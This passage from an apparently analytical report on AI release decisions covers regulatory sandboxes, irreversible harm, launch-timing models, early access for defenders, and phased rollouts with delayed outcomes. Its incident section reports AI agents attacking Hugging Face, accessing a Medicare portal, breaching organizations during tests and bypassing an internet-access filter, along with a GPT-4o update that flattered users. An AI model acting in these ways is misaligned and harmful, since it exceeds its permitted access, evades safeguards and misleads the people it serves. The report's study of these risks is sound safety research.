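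The rule depends on developers being at least as optimistic as society. A more pessimistic developer might run a smaller pilot than the limit allowed, and the regulator would learn too little. The model also measures welfare by the planner's beliefs, so the rule's reliability depends on how accurately the regulator estimates the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company voluntarily limiting a release.

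If a release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule becomes a single decision: allow it if the expected benefit is greater than the expected damage, and forbid it otherwise. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which rules out a partial release that lets some people wait for the result. Gans's irreversible case still allows this, since people who have not adopted AI can wait.

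### Limits that move with the regulator's evidence

The two-stage rule assumes that the regulator sees the test results. In practice, a developer may learn in private, and the regulator may not know how quickly the developer is learning, or whether it is learning at all. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) look for the policy that performs best in the worst case. They arrive at an adaptive sandbox, in which the developer pays no additional tax for going further, up to a limit that changes as new information arrives.

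The 2024 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper explains the reasoning for a fixed limit. The developer chooses how far to take a technology and learns about its harms as it goes. Progress is irreversible, and for any given belief about the harms, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. Below the limit, extra progress is untaxed, so the developer stops if it receives bad enough news, and the regulator would want it to stop then too. At the limit, the developer has to stop regardless of what it has learned.

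The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where news is good enough for the developer to continue but not good enough for the regulator to want it to. They show that the worst case can be extremely bad under many other policies, including a tax that rises steadily with progress. In that case, the developer learns nothing at first, and later the absence of bad news keeps it just optimistic enough to continue. They consider this pattern natural when harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the technology seem safer.

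A fixed limit also stops a developer that has strong evidence of safety, since the regulator can't distinguish strong optimism from weak. An adaptive limit partly solves this by rising or falling with the regulator's own beliefs, and it should not respond to what the developer claims to have learned. The 2025 version adds that the adaptive sandbox is the only robust policy a regulator can apply without committing in advance.

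When harm is detected late, a limit based on the regulator's beliefs gives the regulator a reason to gather its own evidence. If it learns about harm only through public reports that take four cycles to arrive, the limit will also respond four cycles late. The developer may privately grow more confident during that time, but under this policy it can't use that confidence to justify further expansion.

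### Where the models disagree

Acemoglu and Lensman mention that the information produced by early adoption might justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave the question for later research. Gans accepts that irreversibility can justify caution. Their recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether people can discover harm without deployment and whether they can reverse deployment afterwards.

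Even a fairly weak laboratory test can make it better to delay release. In the many-period version of the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a lag of four cycles, immediate full release has an expected value of 9.3. Waiting four cycles for a laboratory test that detected harm as reliably as release does would be worth 13.0, and waiting would remain the better choice if the test took up to ten cycles. If the test detected only some harmful systems but never raised a false alarm, waiting four cycles would still be better as long as it detected at least 32% of them (own arithmetic).

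Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when what is being tested behaves the same way in real use, as drugs and building materials do, and are less reliable when harm depends on how people respond. For example, a trial in schools might show that AI makes work harder to assess and lowers students' motivation, but miss later benefits from personalised learning. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once widely used. This objection is convincing for social effects that build up across a population, but weaker for a model's ability to give dangerous instructions, which testers can examine directly.

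The need to learn from real use does not by itself justify full release. OpenAI, for example, found the failures in its long-running model during limited internal use. Gans's all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that the chance of a signal equals the share of users who have the system. If full release of a harmful system would produce 100 independent reports, a 5% pilot would have a 99% chance of producing at least one, compared with 5% under Gans's assumption (own arithmetic). The assumption is reasonable only for harms so rare that even a full release might produce just one or two reports. Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

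Being able to withdraw a system matters more the longer harm takes to detect. Suppose, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that a developer who discovers harm has probability η of being unable to withdraw the system, in which case the damage continues indefinitely. The table shows how large η can be before immediate full release becomes worse than never releasing, assuming a 20% probability of harm and a discount factor of 0.95 (own arithmetic).

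| Detection lag, in cycles | Highest acceptable chance that withdrawal fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 12 or more | None |

A developer that expects to learn of harm within one cycle can accept considerable doubt about whether it could withdraw its system, but with a lag of ten cycles it would have to be almost certain that it could. The table holds η constant, although η may well rise during the lag as people come to rely on the system.

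## Models of harm that cannot be undone

In most of the models so far, a developer can discover a bad release and do better afterwards, but some harms rule this out. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them, and withdrawing a system does not reverse any deaths it has caused. In the economic models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, irreversible adoption makes planners more cautious. Irreversible harm also undermines the regret guarantees.

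### Why regret bounds fail

Regret bounds usually assume payoffs between 0 and 1, which limits how much any single decision can lose. If the worst mistake loses 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the range must widen to include it, and a bound equal to 10 ordinary mistakes grows to 10,000. The proofs also assume that a decision maker who discovers a mistake can still switch to a better option.

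*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm and points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Even in reinforcement learning, where actions can have lasting effects, proofs often assume that all of these effects are reversible. Most methods try every option to see what works, so they are safe only if catastrophe is impossible.

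Suppose that harm from a released system has a 2% chance of becoming irreversible in each cycle. If the developer detects harm after a lag of d cycles, the chance that it has already become irreversible is 1 − 0.98^d, which is 7.8% for a lag of four cycles and 33% for a lag of 20 (own arithmetic, as are the other figures in this part). In the running example, a harmful system loses 36 relative to holding over the four cycles before detection. If irreversible harm means that damage of 10 per cycle continues after withdrawal, the expected loss rises by another 12 over 20 cycles and by about 1,550 over 2,000 cycles. The loss caused by the lag then grows with the number of cycles, so average regret per cycle approaches 0.78 instead of zero.

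Regret can also leave out almost all of the harm from a catastrophe. Once everything of value is gone, all options are worth the same, so the decision maker incurs no further regret whatever it does.

A risk that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly to give a lasting chance of survival. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in cycle t is 2%/√t. In a regret analysis, this would count as successful learning, because the average risk per cycle approaches zero. But the chance of surviving 2,500 cycles is only about 14%, and it keeps falling as the horizon grows. For a lasting chance of survival, the developer must keep the sum of the per-cycle risks below a fixed limit, however many cycles there are.

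### Asking for help

A decision maker can sometimes ask for help instead of learning by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* looks for conditions that allow a formal guarantee against catastrophe, and argues that AI in high-stakes uses should have a designated supervisor to consult.

A simple example (own arithmetic) shows why this helps. Suppose each new kind of situation offers two actions, one safe and one catastrophic, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. A system that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten kinds of situation. Experience would not improve its guesses, because the first mistake is catastrophic and leaves no chance to apply the lesson. If the system instead asks a supervisor about each kind once and remembers the answers, it needs ten questions, whether it runs for 20 cycles or 2,000. But if every situation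 is new, it has to ask every time.

The example assumes that the supervisor knows the safe action and answers before the system acts, and that the system can tell a new kind of situation from a familiar one. Human supervision of an AI system may meet these conditions for known dangers, such as deleting a company's records. It offers much less protection against a harm that takes four cycles to surface, since the supervisor will approve the first harmful actions without seeing any sign of harm, just as the developer did when releasing the system.

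### The option value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can make sense to hold back from an irreversible project even if its expected payoff is positive, because going ahead gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat the opportunity to invest as an option, so a company should invest only if the expected profit also covers the value of keeping that option open.

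Suppose the developer in the running example can never withdraw its system after release. If it holds the system back, it will learn from laboratory tests after d cycles whether the system is harmful. Immediate release is worth 20(1 − 10μ), where μ is the probability of harm, and waiting is worth (20 − d)(1 − μ). With a probability of harm of 5% and a wait of four cycles, release is worth 10 and waiting 15.2. Immediate release is better only if

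μ < d/(180 + d).

| Cycles until the tests give an answer | Immediate release is best below this probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 4.3% |
| 16 | 8.2% |
| 20 (too late to use) | 10% |

If the developer could withdraw a harmful system when the answer arrived, the threshold would be 10% in every row (own arithmetic). Irreversibility therefore matters most when the answer will come soon. A slower answer raises the threshold because it makes waiting less useful, even though release is equally dangerous. If the answer can come only from using the system, waiting has no option value, and the developer would need a pilot whose effects it could reverse.

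### When a lag favours an early start

In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found that the usual case for waiting under uncertainty can weaken or reverse if a project takes time to build. A company that waits for good news then has to wait again while it builds, whereas starting early still lets it abandon the project if the news is bad.

For example, suppose preparing a system for release costs 1, and after four cycles the developer will learn whether the system is worth 1 or −1 per cycle, with equal probability. Over 20 cycles, if preparation takes no time, releasing now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 7.5. If preparation takes four cycles, starting now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 5.5. Doubling the uncertainty, to 2 or −2 per cycle, raises the advantage of starting now from 1.5 to 3.5 (own arithmetic).

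Bar-Ilan and Strange's result supports preparing early. The lag they study comes before the system reaches any users, so a developer that abandons the system loses only what it has spent. With a detection lag, people are exposed from the first cycle and any harm is detected only later, so the result gives no reason to release sooner.

### The simplest launch-date rule

A developer may also wait because safety research is making the system less dangerous. Suppose a launch at time t succeeds with probability p(t) and otherwise ends in catastrophe. Until the launch, some other disaster could destroy the benefit at a rate of r per year. The chance of reaching a successful launch is then

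e^(−rt) · p(t).

Waiting slightly longer raises p at the rate p′ but risks losing everything at the rate r. The two effects balance when

p′/p = r.

The developer should therefore wait while the proportional improvement in the chance of success exceeds the background risk, and launch when the improvement falls to the level of that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model by Binder in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

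Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. The table, calculated for this report, shows how much the answer depends on the background risk.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |
| 2.5% | 5 months | 19% |

Much of the disagreement about launch dates is therefore about what r should include. The risk that humanity will be destroyed by something other than AI may be a fraction of a percent per year. For an individual, r also includes the risk of dying from any other cause before the benefits arrive.

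### Bostrom's model

Bostrom uses the individual's risk. His model is about superintelligence, AI that could greatly outperform people in fields such as medical research. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, equivalent to a 2.5% risk of death each year. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everybody immediately. Launching now rather than never would then raise life expectancy if

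(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

where x is the probability of failure. This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When waiting can make the launch safer, Bostrom's best delay is

t = (1/k) · ln[x₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here x₀ is the risk of failure today and k is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards. A selection of his results follows.

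| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only if the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, any launch that the formula delays still has a 19% chance of killing everyone (own arithmetic).

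Other assumptions can greatly change the best launch date. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, immediate launch is best in the basic model. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. Adding risk aversion to these assumptions makes the best delay 4.4 years.

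Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. When his model includes this pattern, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

He also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests identify very dangerous systems but provide little information about moderately dangerous ones, since a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. Even so, testing raises the expected payoff, because the developer can launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures. In this model, late evidence matters only if it arrives before the launch, because there are no decisions left to make afterwards.

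Bostrom doesn't derive a policy from these results. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing hardware could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly once the pause ended.

### Objections to the launch dates

The person-affecting premise attracted the most criticism. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another objected that counting life-years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end.

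Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but that it is worth examining because it may be part of a more plausible moral view. He said that concern for children does favour waiting, although concern for elderly parents favours launching sooner. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. This is a fair defence of the analysis he did, but it means the dates are only one input to a decision about when to launch.

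The premise matters a great deal, because a reader's recalculation shows that a modest concern for future people is enough to remove the case for haste. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people alive today a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up 10% of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The extra wait would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6% (own arithmetic). The same 10% sacrifice delays every launch in Bostrom's table by at least four years, including those he would make immediately.

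Some readers pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader thought Bostrom had deliberately left out such outcomes as too exotic. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the 97% limit would fall to 49% (own arithmetic).

Other readers suggested that people could extend their lives without superintelligence, through longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures for possible revival). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a later launch, but noted that few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. In his formula, the best delay grows without limit as the yearly risk of death before the launch approaches the yearly risk after it.

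### Early access for defenders

A developer can also limit irreversible harm by giving a new model to some people before others. This matters most for models that find flaws in software, because the same ability helps defenders fix the flaws and attackers exploit them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a developer that gives such a system to defenders first and to everyone else W weeks later.

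Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, then wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and a way to exploit it, or work backwards from a released fix. Each week, an attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model used. If both sides used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attackers would be ready to exploit a single flaw after about 7 weeks on average, and defenders would release a fix after about 10. If attackers had only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they would need about 12 weeks (our calculation from the estimated probabilities).

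The gap in capability between the two sides' models therefore matters more than how capable the models are. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent, but the defenders' welfare hardly changed, rising from −13.8 to −13.2. One unit is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that no user has fixed. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had Opus 4.6, the defenders' welfare rose to −9.5. Neither withholding the new model from everyone nor releasing it to everyone at once creates such a gap.

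The developer chooses W to maximise

defenders' welfare − c · W,

where c is the loss from each week of delay. The best window ends when another week of protection is no longer worth c. It is longer if the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one, and shorter if delay is expensive. For Mythos Preview it is 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week window improves welfare by 3.5 compared with immediate public release, and the delay costs 1.2 (own arithmetic from their value of c).

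The window lengths are much less certain than the advantage of giving defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues had no data on c, so they chose a value for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The weekly probabilities are estimates by a language model playing five different experts. When they varied those probabilities within the simulated experts' range of disagreement, some early access for defenders was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. They also note that a company bearing the cost of delay may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

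### When withholding a model delays the wrong people

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers stay one model behind for the whole window. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers the case where they can get a comparable model elsewhere, for example by stealing one or using a foreign release. Restriction then delays each group only until it finds a substitute.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and ordinary defenders 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months. Restriction gives attackers more total time with the capability than defenders, after discounting, exactly when the attackers' rate is higher. By contrast, an immediate public release adds

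q · e^(−λt)

to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.50q for defenders after one year and 0.39q for sophisticated attackers (own arithmetic), because more of the attackers would have had a substitute by then anyway.

This does not settle whether to release the model. Public access also helps opportunistic attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute on their own, and published weights cannot be recalled. In a simple version of Commey's model, release is better than restriction only if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than

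ρθ/(1 − θ),

where ρ is the yearly discount rate. To find θ, take the advantage of restriction if these attackers could never get a substitute, and divide it by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a θ of 0.6 means that release is better if attackers wait less than 1.9 years on average. A θ of 0.9 cuts this to about four months (own arithmetic). If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, restriction is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

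If those attackers already have an equivalent model, restriction does not slow them. Release is then better if the yearly gain for defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from additional opportunistic misuse, exceeds ρ times the one-time irreversible loss.

Early access for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders do this at a rate of u per year and the window lasts w years, the probability of success is

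u/(u + λ) · [1 − e^(−(u + λ)w)],

where λ is the attackers' rate. In the baseline, u is 2.5, so a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. No window can do better than 72% (own arithmetic). If defenders are slow and attackers fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. A longer window would barely help, but faster deployment by defenders would.

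Commey also compares four policies in a fuller model: restricted access, early access for defenders, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Early access does best in the baseline, narrowly ahead of publication with safeguards. The safeguards deter some casual misuse, although sophisticated users can remove them. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards is best in 44%, early access in 31%, restriction in 18% and publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. Restriction's share rises from 8% when the assumptions vary over a narrow range to 32% when they vary over a wide one.

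Together, the two models suggest caution about the 24-week window. If attackers found substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, the chance that they still had none when the window ended would be only 65% (own arithmetic). The window would also be as long as the detection lag in the running example, which is four cycles of six weeks. A developer that published the weights when the window closed would have evidence of harm only from the first cycle of use, and could no longer withdraw the model when evidence from later cycles arrived.

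## Evidence from practice: phased releases and recorded lags

Software companies often release an update to a few users first, then widen access in steps, checking for problems before each step. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turns this practice into an algorithm with a formal limit on harm. It is one of the few methods that a release team could run as written, which makes it useful for studying how a detection lag affects a careful rollout.

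### A budget for harm

A new group of users arrives at each stage. The algorithm gives the new version to some of them at random and leaves the others, the control group, with the old one. The loss from a stage is how much worse the people with the new version did, in total, than they would have done with the old one. Nobody can observe this directly because each person uses only one version, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group.

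The developer chooses two numbers in advance: a budget B, which is the largest total loss it will accept, and a cap p on the probability of exceeding that budget. The algorithm then divides p among the stages. If stage t has a tolerance of pₜ, the release as a whole respects the cap as long as

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T) ≥ 1 − p.

With ten equal stages and a cap of 5%, each stage has a tolerance of 0.51% (own arithmetic). The next group is the largest number of people, m, for which

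E[loss(m)] + z · SD[loss(m)] ≤ B.

Here loss(m) is the total loss so far plus the predicted loss from giving the new version to m more people, and SD is its standard deviation. The multiplier z depends on the stage's tolerance and is about 2.57 for a tolerance of 0.51%. If no group is small enough, nobody new gets the new version. The group never exceeds half of the arriving users. Li and colleagues call an even split the "max-power stage", and the budget does not cover the final step from there to a full launch.

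Suppose 500 users arrive at each stage, the budget is 500 units and the developer knows almost nothing about the update beforehand. The first group is 13 people. The second group grows to the maximum of 250 if the first does better by one unit per person on average, and to 139 if it does worse by the same amount (own arithmetic from the algorithm's formulas). The group grows even after a bad result because the developer now knows roughly how bad the update is, so it needs less of the budget as a margin for uncertainty and can use more to cover a predictable loss. The rule limits total harm, but a developer that wants to stop once an update is probably harmful needs a separate stopping rule.

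In 5,000 simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% allowed. Results were similar when outcomes were either good or bad and when extreme outcomes were common. The limit failed when the update got steadily worse from stage to stage, because the algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones. If an update starts badly and then improves, a small budget can run out before the improvement comes. Reserving a fifth of the budget for the last five stages made later expansion faster.

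Li and colleagues also simulated individual outcomes using averages from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it was close to the algorithm's schedule when most of the budget was held back for later stages. The new version's average was at least as good as the old one's at every stage, so the comparison can't show whether either schedule would have contained a harmful update.

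### What late outcomes break

The algorithm chooses each group after observing the outcomes of all earlier groups. If some of those outcomes arrive late, any harm they include is not yet counted against the budget, so more of the budget appears to remain than actually does.

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to release its system to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users over the first four cycles, with a budget of 1. Benefits appear immediately and damage appears four cycles later. If the system is harmful, the developer records a gain of 0.76 over those cycles while the true loss is 0.76 × 9 = 6.84, almost seven times the budget. If damage also appeared immediately, the developer would have seen a loss of 0.09 after the first cycle and could have stopped there (own arithmetic).

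A fixed schedule has the same weakness. Li and colleagues mention that Apple's App Store offers seven-day phased releases. A harm that takes eight days to surface would appear too late to slow such a release.

One fix is to count all outstanding outcomes against the budget as if they were bad. In the example, each cycle of full release could lose 9, so a budget of 1 covers outstanding use equal to 11% of one such cycle. That allows a pilot with 2.8% of users if the lag is four cycles, or 11% if it is one cycle. With the four-cycle lag, counting only the expected loss of 1 per cycle would allow a 25% pilot, but with a 20% chance of losing nine times the budget (own arithmetic). Like Lancewicki and colleagues' pessimistic estimates, the cautious version requires a figure for the worst possible damage.

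### Staying close to the current system

A developer that already has a working system can set its limit relative to that system. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Write r₀ for the average payoff of the existing option, r(a) for that of option a, and α for the share the company can afford to lose. The constraint is

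Σₛ r(a(s)) ≥ (1 − α) · r₀ · t,

where the sum runs over the first t rounds and the inequality has to hold for every t. The left side minus the right is the budget, and each round with the existing option adds αr₀ to it. If r₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%, that is 0.05 per round. Trying an option that pays 0.4 uses up 0.05, and trying one that pays nothing uses up 0.45, or nine rounds of savings (own arithmetic).

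The simplest plan is to save up first and experiment later. It multiplies the regret rate by about 1/(αr₀), which is 20 here. Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, mixes the two. In each round it picks the most promising option, as ordinary UCB does, and then works out what the budget would be if every option tried so far were as bad as the data plausibly allow. If that figure is negative, it uses the existing option instead. With K options, the constraint then adds a loss proportional to

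K ln T / (αr₀),

and a lower bound shows that no method can avoid a penalty of this kind, apart from the logarithm. When payoffs can change in any way, the penalty they prove contains (αr₀)² in place of αr₀, so the factor of 20 becomes 400. They leave open whether a better method could reduce it.

The test of the method used an existing option with a reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α at 10%, the method's average regret eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB. A competing method had lower regret, but it was guaranteed to meet the constraint only at the end of the horizon, and it lost too much early on.

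*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to options with shared characteristics, where the best choice may differ from one user to the next. Its method falls back on the existing policy only a limited number of times, however many rounds there are. With three characteristics, αr₀ at 0.05, an existing policy that is sometimes the best one, and noise of one unit, that limit exceeds 20,000 rounds (own arithmetic from the paper's bound). Such a guarantee is useful if each round is one user, but not if each round is a release decision.

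Late results do less damage to these methods than to a budget based on recorded losses. Conservative UCB counts every past choice at a pessimistic estimate, whether or not its result has arrived. The constraint should therefore hold despite a lag if the delay doesn't depend on how good a result is, but this protection fails if bad results arrive later than good ones. Even when the constraint holds, a lag means the developer has to build up a larger reserve before it can experiment. For an option that might yield nothing, this takes nine rounds for one trial, and 36 for four trials before the first result arrives (own arithmetic).

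The running example exposes another limit. Before a first release, the alternative is to hold, which has a payoff of 0. Since 10% of that is also 0, the developer could never accumulate enough to try anything risky. Wu and colleagues' model also doesn't allow payoffs below zero, which rules out a system that loses 9 per cycle. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) addresses the first problem by adding a fixed reserve, set from outside, that permits a limited deficit, much like Li and colleagues' budget. Data from before deployment improve the method's estimates but don't enlarge the reserve, so a good test record doesn't entitle the developer to do more harm.

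### Rollout methods that expect delay

*Prudent-Banker* builds the delay into its safety check. It relies almost entirely on a trusted policy at first and shifts towards a learning method only when the results that have arrived show the trusted policy to be worse by more than a set threshold. The threshold includes slack for losses that have not yet arrived, which the paper calls "hidden debt". This slack grows with the square root of the total delay. The total doesn't have to be known in advance, because the method starts with a low estimate and restarts with a higher one whenever delays exceed it.

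In the worst case, the algorithm's regret matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, while its regret against the trusted policy grows at most with the logarithm of the total delay. But the trusted policy must give every option, even the dangerous ones, a minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, the slack starts at 40 and reaches about 419 for a delay of three cycles over the 20-cycle horizon (own arithmetic). Since payoffs run from 0 to 1, the true difference over 20 cycles can't exceed 20, so a developer making release decisions would stay close to its trusted policy throughout.

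*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) presents a method for comparing two versions while people are still joining the test and outcomes are still coming in. Developers can check the results as often as they like without invalidating the error rates, and the method makes no assumption about how long outcomes take. In a simulation with 500 users, the new version's payoffs arrived sooner but were smaller, so it looked better at first and worse later. In 99% of 200 runs, the estimated range for the difference between the versions contained the true value at every point in time.

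They also applied the method to a canary test, a trial of new software on some live devices before a general release. Engineers assigned half of the devices to the new version, which ran out of memory and crashed more often. Such crashes are delayed because a device may take minutes or hours to use up its memory. The method detected the increase in crashes almost immediately.

The method estimates only how many devices would have crashed by now if all of them had the new version, so a device that has not crashed yet counts as zero. Lindon and Kallus state that it shows what is known so far and does not determine which version is better. This limit hardly matters for a memory leak that shows up within hours. But if a harm lags by four cycles, the method could correctly show no harm so far in each cycle before the harm appears, which is when a developer most needs to know what is coming.

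Large companies have automated much of the checking. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes health checks that compare users of a new version with a control group to determine whether the next phase can proceed. Meta tracks how often each check raises a false alarm or misses a problem. AI models add complications that ordinary software mostly lacks. Conditions may change during the comparison, and a retrained model may have learned from the same corrupted data that prompted the retraining, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out. The paper finds little formal work on phased releases in these circumstances.

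### Dates from recorded incidents

The running example assumes a lag of four cycles. Incidents at AI developers give some idea of real lags if four dates are kept separate: when the harm happened, when the developer detected it, when somebody disclosed it and when the developer stopped it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually complete dates. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. By 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but a test on a small share of users gave good results because those users liked it. A harm budget based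 on the same measure would also have allowed the expansion.

The 2026 incidents involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In another case, an Australian Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

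Two other cases have less precise dates. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes a disclosure on 30 July of incidents going back to April. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI had stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September.

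| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Disclosed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | By 29 April | About 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 44–74 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, by the victim | 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 120 days |
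| Internet filter | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

### From days to decision cycles

Anthropic's release dates are one measure of the decision cycle. The company published its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* on 9 June 2026, and ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported test results in *Claude Opus 5* on 24 July. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The intervals are 45, 39 and 21 days, an average of five weeks. Counting smaller models too would shorten the intervals.

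Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that models held the lead on its Capabilities Index for a median of about seven weeks. This only indirectly indicates how often developers make decisions about their models, because the lead can pass from one company to another without either changing its schedule, and a developer may release several models that never take the lead. The index also doesn't record decisions to widen access, change a safeguard or withdraw a feature.

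Dividing the times to detection by three possible cycle lengths gives the following values of d (own arithmetic).

| Incident | 3-week cycle | 5-week cycle | 7-week cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Medicare portal | 2.1–3.5 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.9–1.5 |
| Anthropic's evaluations, at most | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A value below 1 means that the developer detected the incident before the next release decision. Where the month of detection is known, d ranges from about 0.1 to 3.5, though it could be as high as 5.7 if Anthropic discovered its earliest incident just before disclosing it. The running example's lag of four cycles is therefore at the slow end of what developers have recorded. The table applies Anthropic's release intervals to OpenAI's incidents, so the values are rough.

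### Why the recorded lags are probably too short

Like any incident record, the table leaves out harms that nobody has detected yet, so an average lag calculated from it can be much too short. Suppose 100 harms began 26 weeks ago, and each undiscovered harm has the same chance of being discovered in any given week, with an average wait of a year. By now, people would have discovered about 39 of them, after an average of 12 weeks, which is less than a quarter of the true average lag (own arithmetic).

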